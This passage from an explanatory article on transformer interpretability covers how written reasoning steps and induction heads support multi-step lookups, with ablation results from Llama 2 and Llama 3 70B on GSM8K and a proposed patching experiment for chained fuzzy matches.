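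The same task was much harder without written steps. A six-layer model with eight heads per layer learned its 150,000 training examples almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones. Six layers should be enough to follow five rules, so the difficulty seems to be learning the chain from a single yes-or-no answer. The evidence for the two-layer circuit comes from observing attention and decoding internal vectors, without interventions, and only about 20% of training runs converged within 250 epochs.

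Written steps help only if each one is easy to find from the last. When Maltoni and Ferrara gave the tree task to their two-layer model, it wrote 99.7% of paths correctly from the goal up to the root, but only 54% from the root down to the goal. Each upward step takes a single lookup, whereas to write the path downwards the model has to find the whole path before it writes the first step. Alternatively, it could write the path upwards first and then reverse it. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, a 2025 theoretical paper, studies this approach in one-layer transformers and proves that they can learn it through training.

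There is some evidence that large models also need induction heads when they reason in writing. Song and colleagues removed induction heads from two models with 70 billion parameters and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The prompts included ten worked solutions. Each model has 5,120 heads:

| Model | Heads removed | Intact model | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
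|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 59% | 21% | 52% |
| Llama 2 70B | 250 | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 89% | 92% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 250 | 89% | 51% | 87% |

The researchers suggest that the models need to copy earlier results into later calculations. But they must also copy numbers from the question and follow the format of the worked solutions, and the experiment does not separate these uses. It also did not spare FV heads. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), Dutta and colleagues (2024) found more specific evidence in Llama 2, where some early heads moved information between related items in the part of the problem the model was currently solving.

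### Chains of fuzzy matches

None of these studies shows a chain of fuzzy matches in a large pretrained model. The circuits for trees, two-link chains and logical rules come from small models that match identical symbols. Kim and colleagues studied large models, but their chains consist of facts stored in the weights rather than matches in the prompt.

Song and colleagues tested one fuzzy lookup in several pretrained models. Given "bear snake fox poppy plate BEAR SNAKE FOX POPPY", a model should continue with "PLATE", which requires it to match words despite the change to capitals. Removing 50 induction heads lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads. However, each word needs only one lookup, so the task doesn't test whether models can use the result of one lookup as the query for the next.

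A direct test could use a text that says the key is in the bureau and, in a separate passage, that the writing desk is in the study. To find which room the key is in, a model would have to look up the key, get "bureau" and match it with "writing desk". Researchers could then patch the intermediate result from "bureau" to "wardrobe" and check whether the second lookup moves to a passage about a clothes cupboard.
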